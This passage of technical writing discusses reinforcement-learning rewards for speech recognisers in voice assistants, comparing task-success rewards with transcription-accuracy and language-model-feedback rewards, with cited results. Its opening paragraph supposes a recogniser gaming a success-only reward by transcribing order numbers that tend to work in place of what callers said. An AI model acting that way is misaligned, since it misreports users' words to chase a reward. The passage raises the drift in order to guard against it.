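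A recogniser trained only on whether calls succeed could drift in the same way. For the earlier caller who misread an email and said "fifteen" instead of "fifty", the reward would favour the transcript "fifty". The recogniser might learn to write order numbers that tend to work instead of the numbers callers say. By analogy with the translation results, a developer should keep some reward for accurate transcription as well as for success.

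Other recent work rewards recognisers for accurate transcription rather than task success. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) uses GRPO to reduce the difference between the recogniser's text and a reference transcript. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) adds a separate reward for getting keywords right. This is closer to what a voice assistant needs, because a developer could treat order numbers and names as the keywords.

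In *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback*, Ling and Ye (2025) train a Microsoft recogniser with a reward that needs no reference transcripts. The reward combines the recogniser's own score with the likelihood a language model assigns to the text in a given setting, such as an order at Starbucks. Across three test sets, the word error rate on entities averaged 17.4%, compared with 22.2% for a recogniser trained on its own best guesses. The reward helps when the wrong transcript is implausible. But "cancel order fifty" is as plausible as "cancel order fifteen", and "Rachel" is more plausible than "Rachyl", so the reward would not help with the number and would probably make recognition of the name worse.

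Ling and Ye also found smaller gains on food orders, which they attribute to rare names that never appeared in the recogniser's sampled transcripts. A reward for task success would have the same limit. If the recogniser never writes "Rachyl", training can't reward that spelling to make it more likely, so the assistant will have to ask the caller to spell the name.
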